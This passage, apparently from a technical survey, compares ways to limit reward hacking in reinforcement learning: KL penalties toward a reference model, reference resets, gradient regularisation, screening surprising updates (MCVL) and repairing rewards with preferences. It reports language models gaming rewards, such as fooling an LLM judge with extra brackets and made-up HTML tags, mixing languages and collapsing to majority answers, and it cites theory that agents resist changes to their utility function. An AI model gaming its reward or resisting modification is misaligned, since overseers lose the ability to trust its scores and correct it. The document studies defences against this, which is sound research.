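For the driving agents, researchers trained a small clone to serve as the reference. With a language model, developers usually freeze a copy of the model just before reinforcement learning and use that as the reference. The prompt is the situation, and the whole reply is a single action. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) notes that the best policy under the usual KL penalty is again the tilted prior.

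Training programs estimate the penalty token by token. If r is the reference's probability for a token divided by the current model's, a common estimate is r − ln r − 1. This is zero when the two models agree and 1.4 when the current model makes a token ten times as likely as the reference does. Its average over tokens sampled from the current model equals the policy-to-prior KL divergence. The calculation requires keeping the reference model in memory and running it on every reply.

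### What the reference imitates

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A copy of the model from that stage is a prior over what people write, including their mistakes, spam and bad advice, so intended behaviour is only part of what it covers. Fine-tuning on examples of good replies, which is behavioural cloning, brings the model closer to what its developers want.

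How close a reference model is to the intended behaviour depends on who wrote the examples it was trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes fine-tuning the smaller reasoning model on about 2.3 million examples in which other language models, such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, had written most of the replies. People shaped these examples less directly, by choosing the prompts and the filters, which removed, for example, very repetitive replies and code that failed tests. Keeping a policy close to the fine-tuned model would preserve those choices, along with any habits the model had learned from the other models.

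Some training recipes skip this stage. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, starts reinforcement learning from a base version of Qwen2.5-32B. A reference taken from that model would be mainly a text predictor, like Mixtral in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

### When a learned model gives the reward

No program can check whether a reply is helpful. Developers therefore ask people to compare pairs of replies, then train a reward model to predict their choices. Gao and colleagues wanted to measure what happens when a policy optimises such a proxy for human judgement, so they needed a true reward they could compute. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels.

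As reinforcement learning raised the proxy score, the true score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π₀), the true score followed the curve

d · (a − b ln d),

where a and b depend on the proxy. The peak is at ln d = a/b − 1. If a is three times b, for instance, the true score peaks at about 55 nats and is back at its starting value at about 403. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out. For best-of-n sampling the curve was d · (a − bd). The researchers chose this form from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the first curve also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

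The curves show that distance from the reference matters, but not that a KL penalty helps. Gao and colleagues trained most of their models without one. Adding penalties of different strengths did not measurably improve the true score at a given divergence. The penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, as ending training early would have done. They warn that this result could be very sensitive to training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the policy, so even the unpenalised runs were somewhat constrained.

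A newer study found more benefit from the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models to follow general instructions and stopped each run early, based on its win rate in training. GPT-4.1 Nano then compared the models' replies with reference answers. A tuned penalty raised the win rate from 12.8% to 16.9% for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, from 21.7% to 27.6% for the one with 1.5 billion, and from 44.2% to 52.8% for the one with 3 billion. The runs without a penalty also used early stopping, so the penalty must have provided a benefit beyond that of early stopping. The algorithm did not limit each update, which may be why the penalty made more difference than in 2022.

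### Dropping the penalty when a program checks the answer

For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such rewards, and its objective still included the KL penalty. Several later teams removed the penalty, for different reasons.

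- *DAPO* argues that a model learning to reason at length moves far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.
- *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, makes the same observation and adds that the reference copy is not worth its computing cost.
- *TACLer* (2026) removes the penalty to unlock the model's "full potential", and says that training remains stable.
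- *Aryabhata 2* (2026), the report on a model for science and mathematics, explains that the policy and the reference did not both fit in the memory of two graphics processors.

Only *TACLer* comes close to saying that the penalty holds back the search for new strategies. The argument in *DAPO* and *Magistral* is weak as a safety argument, since a large departure under a penalty may only mean that the penalty was small. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 also dropped the penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. Ma and colleagues draw a rule from the literature, which is to drop the penalty for checkable answers and keep it for learned rewards. Olmo 3 does not fit this rule, because part of its training used another language model as the judge.

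These recipes still limit each update. Under the standard setting, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability up once it has grown by 20% since the latest round of sampling. A token at 1% can therefore rise to about 1.2%, while one at 90% has no effective limit. *DAPO* raises the bound to 28% to give rare tokens more room, so going from 1% to 50% takes about 16 rounds instead of 22. Like a reference that moves with the agent, this limit slows departures from the starting model but does not prevent them. *DAPO*'s changes together raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 30% to 50%, but its step-by-step comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

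Direct comparisons give mixed results. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle images and text. Without the penalty, their reasoning improved faster but later declined, and they did worse on general benchmarks. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that training without a penalty easily collapsed, and that a pull strength of only 0.0001 prevented this. Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA used the same strength in *Scaling Up RL* (2025). They think the argument for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, whereas theirs could already reason coherently.

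A penalty this weak has almost no effect on which behaviour is best. If the reference model would give a reply once in a billion attempts, a model that always gives it has a KL divergence of 20.7 nats from the reference. At α = 0.0001 the resulting penalty is 0.002, while a correct answer typically earns 1. The benefit in these studies must come from steadier training, and it is not evidence that such a penalty would prevent reward hacking.

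### Sharpening or discovery

Some researchers think that training on checkable answers only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. The formula for the tilted prior gives this result in the ideal case, since equally rewarded replies keep their original proportions. Suppose that correct replies earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and that α = 0.1. If the reference solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model solves it 96% of the time. If the reference solves it once in a billion attempts, the trained model solves it only 0.002% of the time. At α = 0.001, the formula would make success nearly certain even on that problem, but training would first have to sample a correct reply. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed with their puzzles that the outcome of training depends heavily on the number of correct replies sampled.

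The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. Sampling 32 replies per problem in training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the original model still solved more problems when given enough attempts.

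The tilted prior cannot explain the fall in pass@256, because it raises the chance of success on every problem that the reference can solve at all. The loss must come from the training process, which may, for example, reinforce the solutions that the model samples most often until others disappear. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.001 did not help, as it left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

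The evidence that reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities is weaker. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instructions. They report average gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on the puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from learning the answer format, because the original model put even easy answers in the wrong kind of tag. They also did not test whether the original model could match the trained one if given many attempts at each problem. *DAPO*'s rise from near zero to 50% on AIME has the same limitation, because the score is an average over single attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* leaves open the possibility that longer training may produce abilities that the original model lacks in practice.

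### Resetting the reference

Liu, Diao and colleagues found that in long runs even their weak penalty could come to dominate the training signal and stall progress. When scores on a separate set of validation tasks fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent snapshot of the current model and cleared the optimiser's running averages. When they simply extended the first run, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores rose again.

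Later resets coincided with other changes, such as new tasks, a penalty for replies that never ended and more attempts per problem, so the final results do not show how much the resets contributed. Ackermann and colleagues isolated the effect of resets better. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the true reward, and reset the reference at fixed intervals, normally every 200 steps. Compared with an ordinary KL penalty, resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen 2.5 0.5B. They made little difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B (82.5% and 82.0%). On general instructions, resets did about as well as the ordinary penalty with the two smaller models and worse with the largest, at 49.2% against 52.8%.

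Resetting the reference model is risky if a hack has already begun to spread, because the new reference then includes the hack and the penalty holds the model near it. Validation tasks like those at NVIDIA give some protection if the hack lowers the model's scores on them.

### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets work because they lead the model to flatter peaks of the proxy reward. Between resets, the gradient, which describes how fast the expected reward changes as the model's parameters change, eventually shrank. The reward model also became more accurate about the policy's replies. The researchers therefore tried to get the same effect directly, by maximising

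expected proxy reward − (γ/2) · ‖gradient‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the restraint. This method, gradient regularisation, uses no reference model.

To apply the penalty, the program computes the gradient g₁ of the training loss, moves the parameters a small step ε along g₁, and computes the gradient g₂ there. It then restores the parameters and updates them with g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, so the method penalizes the steep slopes around it. If one of two equally high peaks curves 100 times as sharply, its gradient at the same small distance from the top is 100 times as large, and the penalty, which grows with the square of the gradient, is 10,000 times as large.

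The argument for flat peaks assumes that true quality changes only gradually between similar replies. A proxy that jumps between two such replies must then be wrong about the difference. Suppose the true rewards of similar replies differ by at most m, but for a share p of the pairs that the policy produces, the replies are similar and their proxy rewards differ by more than K, which is larger than m. The researchers prove that the reward model's prediction loss is then at least

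2 · (σ(K) − σ(m))² · p

above the best possible, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). With K = 3, m = 0.5 and p = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022.

In the experiment on general instructions, gradient regularisation won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes, more than the KL penalty at each. The researchers also trained models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a program checked the answers. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model judged them after being given the correct solution. The table shows accuracy on the test problems.

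| Source of the reward | Model size | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

These results support both sides of the dispute over the KL penalty. When a program checked the answers, the penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy and hardly affected the larger one's. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9% after training without the penalty, and adding the penalty prevented this collapse. The researchers saw models trained without the penalty fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

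The comparison is not entirely fair to the KL penalty. In the mathematics experiments, the researchers tuned neither its strength nor γ, and they tried two learning rates for the other two methods but not for the penalty. None of the trained models had more than 3 billion parameters. In a side experiment on summaries with Pythia 1B, gradient regularisation's best win rate was 58.4%, below both the ordinary penalty and resets for the same model, although the length of training may have differed.

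The theory has gaps too. It assumes continuous actions, but text consists of discrete tokens, and in mathematics changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. A proxy can also be wrong over a wide, flat region. For example, a reward model might consistently score longer replies higher, a fault that Gao and colleagues had seen models exploit. Gradient regularisation would do little against this, and unlike a KL penalty, it does not keep the model near any demonstrated behaviour.

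### Loopholes in checkable rewards

Reward hacking is possible even when a program checks answers with complete accuracy, because the full reward usually includes more than correctness. On GSM8K, Ackermann and colleagues gave up to 2 points for the right answer and up to 3 for format, so a wrong whole number in the right format earned three fifths of the maximum. Without restraint, the smaller model over-optimised format. Gradient regularisation made its formatting slightly worse and its answers more accurate.

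They also describe a second result as hacking, but less convincingly. On the harder MATH problems, an unrestrained model's accuracy on the hardest fifth rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while its accuracy on the easiest fifth improved slightly. The checker was right throughout, so this looks more like uneven learning than hacking.

In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, the researchers required the model to write its reasoning between two tags, but it sometimes left the space empty. When they added a reward for length, it sometimes added more empty tags. In early experiments for *Magistral*, the model often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in its replies, which earned full reward because the checker ignored language. Adding 0.1 points for keeping to one language was enough to fix this. The researchers did not test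 whether a KL penalty would have prevented the mixing, but a reference model that writes in one language would at least have discouraged it.

The penalty offers less protection when the hack affects only a few tokens. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without an answer key, where the model earns reward if its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The model can succeed by always giving the same answer, right or wrong. If the reference gives that answer 5% of the time after any reasoning, always giving it adds 3 nats of divergence. Changing the reasoning by 0.05 nats per token over 1,000 tokens would add 50. The penalty therefore favours changing only the answer and not the reasoning, which makes the hack harder to notice.

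## Screening updates or repairing the reward instead

Designers can also use known behaviour without penalising the agent for departing from it. In one method, the agent uses harmless past experience to learn what rewards to expect, so that it can skip updates based on suspicious ones. In another, people state preferences between the agent's runs and those of a known policy, and designers use those preferences to correct the reward.

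### Screening surprising experience

Opryshko and colleagues' screening method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), builds on theory about agents that can rewrite themselves. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that an agent will not choose to change its utility function, which scores outcomes, if it judges the change by its present one. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) likewise finds that agents resist modification if they use their present utility function and foresee how a change would affect their later actions. MCVL uses the agent's present utility function to judge whether to learn from a single experience (one situation, action, reward and next situation).

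The gridworld Box Moving shows how the method works. The agent moves up or down a corridor, and stepping on an arrow moves a box in that direction. The designers want the box to go up. The agent first trains in a safe version, where rewards of +1 and −1 teach it to move the box up. The full version adds a cell at the bottom that gives a reward of +5 each time the agent steps on it. An ordinary learner keeps returning to this cell and steps on down-arrows there, which moves the box down.

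When an MCVL agent first receives the +5, the program takes four steps.

1. **Compare.** A reward model, trained on the agent's experience so far, predicts the reward for each action. If the prediction is close to what the agent received, the program stores the experience for learning without further checks. Here the +5 is a surprise.
2. **Forecast.** The program trains two copies of the agent for 500 updates each, one with the new experience and one without it. The first copy learns to return to the +5 cell, and the second keeps moving the box up.
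3. **Score.** The program runs each copy 20 times for 30 steps. It adds up the discounted rewards that the reward model predicts, plus the agent's present estimate of the value of what follows. These estimates do not yet include the +5, so the first copy gets a lower score.
4. **Decide.** The program keeps the experience only if the first copy scores at least as high as the second. In this case it discards the experience and restarts the run.

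As a control, the researchers put the +5 at the top, where collecting it did not interfere with moving the box up. The reward was just as surprising there, but the agent kept these experiences and learned the best policy. A simpler rule that discards every surprising reward never reached the best performance in the full version.

The forecast has to be long enough for the agent's behaviour to change. Comparing the policies before and after each single update did not reliably prevent hacking. A policy changes only once the agent's value estimates favour the new behaviour, and by then those estimates also rate it highly. Keeping rejected experiences with a large penalty also worked less well than discarding them, because the copies then no longer learned the hack during forecasts, which made later checks less reliable.

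### The 2ε guarantee

If the score of each forecast policy is within ε of its true return, the comparison can be wrong only when the two true returns differ by at most 2ε, since one score could be too high by ε and the other too low by ε. MCVL therefore rejects any experience that would lower the forecast policy's true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

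The assumption carries most of the weight. If the forecasts run in an exact model of the environment and the program averages enough runs, ε is at most

ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q,

where n is the number of steps in each run, ε_R is the reward model's largest error and ε_Q is the largest error in the value estimates. Both errors are relative to the true reward, and they cover all situations, including those where the agent hacks. With the Box Moving settings (γ = 0.95 and n = 30), a reward error of 0.1 and a value error of 1 give an ε of about 1.8, even though rewards there lie between −1 and 1 after scaling. The two scores share many of the same errors, which partly cancel, so the method may do better than this in practice. But the guarantee covers one experience at a time. It does not rule out small losses adding up over many accepted experiences.

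### Results in seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL in four gridworlds, where there was often no usable penalty weight, and in three simulated movement tasks. In all seven, the ordinary learner hacked the reward, and MCVL's true performance was comparable to that of an agent trained on the true reward. To measure how much the screening contributed, they also trained an agent without it. This agent learned from the predictions of a reward model frozen after the hack-free start, so it never received the extra reward from hacking.

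| Task | Flaw in the reward | Did the frozen reward model suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | +5 cell at the bottom | Yes |
| Absent Supervisor | A forbidden shortcut costs nothing when no supervisor is present | No |
| Tomato Watering | A bucket makes all tomatoes look watered | No |
| Rocks and Diamonds | A switch makes rocks pay +10 | Yes |
| Reacher (robot arm) | +50 for holding the arm's tip in one small region | Yes |
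| Ant (four-legged walker) | Bonus for hitting the ground hard at speed | Yes |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | Bonus for running with the front tip very low | Yes |

In most of these tasks, a reward model learned from hack-free data was enough protection by itself. The clearest evidence for screening comes from Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs without screening did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. Tomato Watering is harder to interpret, because MCVL succeeded only because the researchers gave it a model of the environment that tracks which tomatoes are really watered. The unscreened agent did not use such a model.

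### What screening needs

Without hack-free starting data, MCVL hacked in Box Moving just as the ordinary learner did. When it first trained for 300 steps in a safe version of the task, every run avoided the hack. The researchers made the safe gridworlds by removing the loophole, which a designer can do only after finding it. The movement tasks needed no safe version, because 30,000 to 100,000 steps of random movement were unlikely to trigger the hack. The starting data, unlike a behaviour prior, therefore do not have to show good behaviour.

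Clean starting data also helped in a language model. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning after all examples of hacking were removed from its fine-tuning data. But this filtering works only if someone can recognise the hacks.

Screening cannot stop a hack made up of rewards the agent already expects. Opryshko and colleagues give CoastRunners as an example. A reward model trained on ordinary races would learn that hitting targets earns points. The points in the lagoon would then match the model's predictions, so the program would store those experiences without checking them.

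Detection also became less reliable when the full task looked different from the safe one. In Absent Supervisor, showing ten supervisors instead of one changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became inaccurate and the agent caught fewer hacks. Removing two walls after the safe training had a similar effect.

Each check in Box Moving takes 1,000 extra updates and 1,200 simulated steps. In the movement tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual, even though the program checked only surprising rewards. The forecasts also need a simulator or a learned model of the environment. A learned model worked in Box Moving, but the researchers used the true environment for the other movement tasks and did not test a learned one there.

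In language models, a monitor that flags suspected hacks can replace the forecast. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes training monitors on data from outside the task, then penalising or dropping the examples they flag. The best interventions in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* performed about as well as training without a loophole and did not significantly increase hacking. Monitor errors and large differences between training runs remained problems.

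### Correcting the reward with preferences

A flawed reward may be wrong about only a few actions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the proxy reward and add a learned correction g, which depends on the situation, the action and the next situation. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected reward, collect runs from it and from a reference policy, obtain a preference for every pair of runs, and refit g. The reference policy supplies runs for comparison, but the agent is not penalised for moving away from it.

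The fitting step assumes that a person prefers the first run with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much more reward the first run earns than the second. Many corrections could explain the same preferences, so the researchers minimise

preference loss + λ₁ · average of g² over both runs, where the proxy ranked the pair correctly + λ₂ · average of g² over the preferred run, where it ranked the pair wrongly.

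In this formula, g is the total discounted correction over a run. The second term keeps the reward unchanged where the proxy already matches people's preferences. The third penalizes raising the reward of the preferred run, so the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other one.

In the earlier example, the usual act, the improvement and the hack have proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 5 and true rewards of 1, 2 and −5. Suppose the reference policy always chooses the usual act. An agent trained on the proxy always hacks, and by the formula, people prefer the usual act 99.8% of the time. Raising the usual act's reward above 5 or lowering the hack's below 1 would explain this preference equally well. After the first change, the agent would just copy the reference policy. After the second, if the other rewards stay the same, the agent chooses the improvement, even though neither of the compared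 runs contained it, and earns a true reward of 2, well above what it earned with any KL penalty.

The repair can also stop too early. Suppose a fourth action had a true reward of 3 but a proxy reward of only 1.5. Once the agent chose the improvement, its proxy reward would be higher than that of the usual act, which would match people's preference, so nothing would lead the agent to try the fourth action. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give a similar example. A version of their method with extra exploration has a guaranteed limit on how fast its total losses grow, but they did not use that version in their main experiments.

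### How well repair worked

The experiments covered every task in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues except the chatbot: traffic, insulin, the pandemic and the tomatoes. A computer generated the preferences from the true reward. Each round used 361 comparisons each for traffic and the tomatoes, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic.

After two rounds of comparisons, repair had a much higher true return than every alternative in three of the tasks. In the traffic task, it tied with learning a reward from preferences alone. The researchers later extended the comparison with four other preference-based methods to nine runs each. Repair was significantly better than all four at some point in every task except traffic, and none of them was significantly better than repair after the first round.

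Two rounds of the pandemic task amount to 12,482 comparisons, which would take a person more than 200 hours at one minute each. The 6,241 pairs in a round come from only 158 runs, so ranking or scoring the runs might take less time. The simulated preferences also follow the formula that the fitting step assumes, and real people's preferences may not. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, warn that a poor model of how people form preferences can lead to a poor learned reward. In the tomato task, repair got worse when the researchers made the preferences noisier, so that a pair previously labelled correctly 90% of the time was labelled correctly only 75% of the time.

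Repair depends more on a reasonably informative proxy reward than on a good reference policy. Replacing the reference with a randomly initialised policy hardly changed the results, but starting from a random reward function prevented near-optimal performance in the tomato task. A repaired reward can still have loopholes. In the insulin task, training a new policy on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually lowered its true return.

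### The case against distance penalties

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if no good reference policy exists, no penalty strength is likely to produce near-optimal behaviour, so the reward has to change. In their experiments, repairing the reward outperformed the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though the true reward was used to pick the penalties' best distance measure and strength for each task.

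How much this matters depends on the task, since Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties worked much better on the insulin task than on the pandemic task. The comparison is also uneven, because repair uses thousands of answers about the true reward during training. Designers who can get such answers have a good reason to use them, but otherwise the penalty's weaker result may be the best available.

### What designers have to trust

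Designers who use a distance penalty rely on a good prior that gives hacks very little probability. Those who screen updates rely on the agent's current value estimates, and those who repair the reward rely on people to judge behaviour that those people may never have seen before.

A distance penalty would count against AlphaGo's 37th move, however good it was. Screening would probably not have obstructed the move, because winning brings the reward the agent expects from it. Whether repair would have discouraged the move could depend on what people compared. Anyone comparing whole games would know that AlphaGo won, but someone judging the move alone might have thought it was a mistake, as Go players did at the time. Repair has the advantage in CoastRunners, since people can easily tell a boat that finishes the race from one that circles the lagoon and catches fire.

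People can also mislead the correction by rewarding a promising step as if it were the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how common reward-learning methods give high reward to situations that people expect to lead to success. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw a related failure when they learned the tomato reward from scratch. After 1,800 comparisons, the learned function rewarded every step into a tomato's cell, so the agent stayed at one tomato instead of watering them all. They did not see this failure when they started from the original proxy and repaired it.

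Human judgement may become less dependable as agents improve. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) expect in *MONA* that future systems may learn strategies too sophisticated for people to evaluate safely. Using people's preferences between such strategies to repair the reward could make it worse. A distance penalty does not require anyone to understand the new behaviour, so it also penalises behaviour that people would have approved of.
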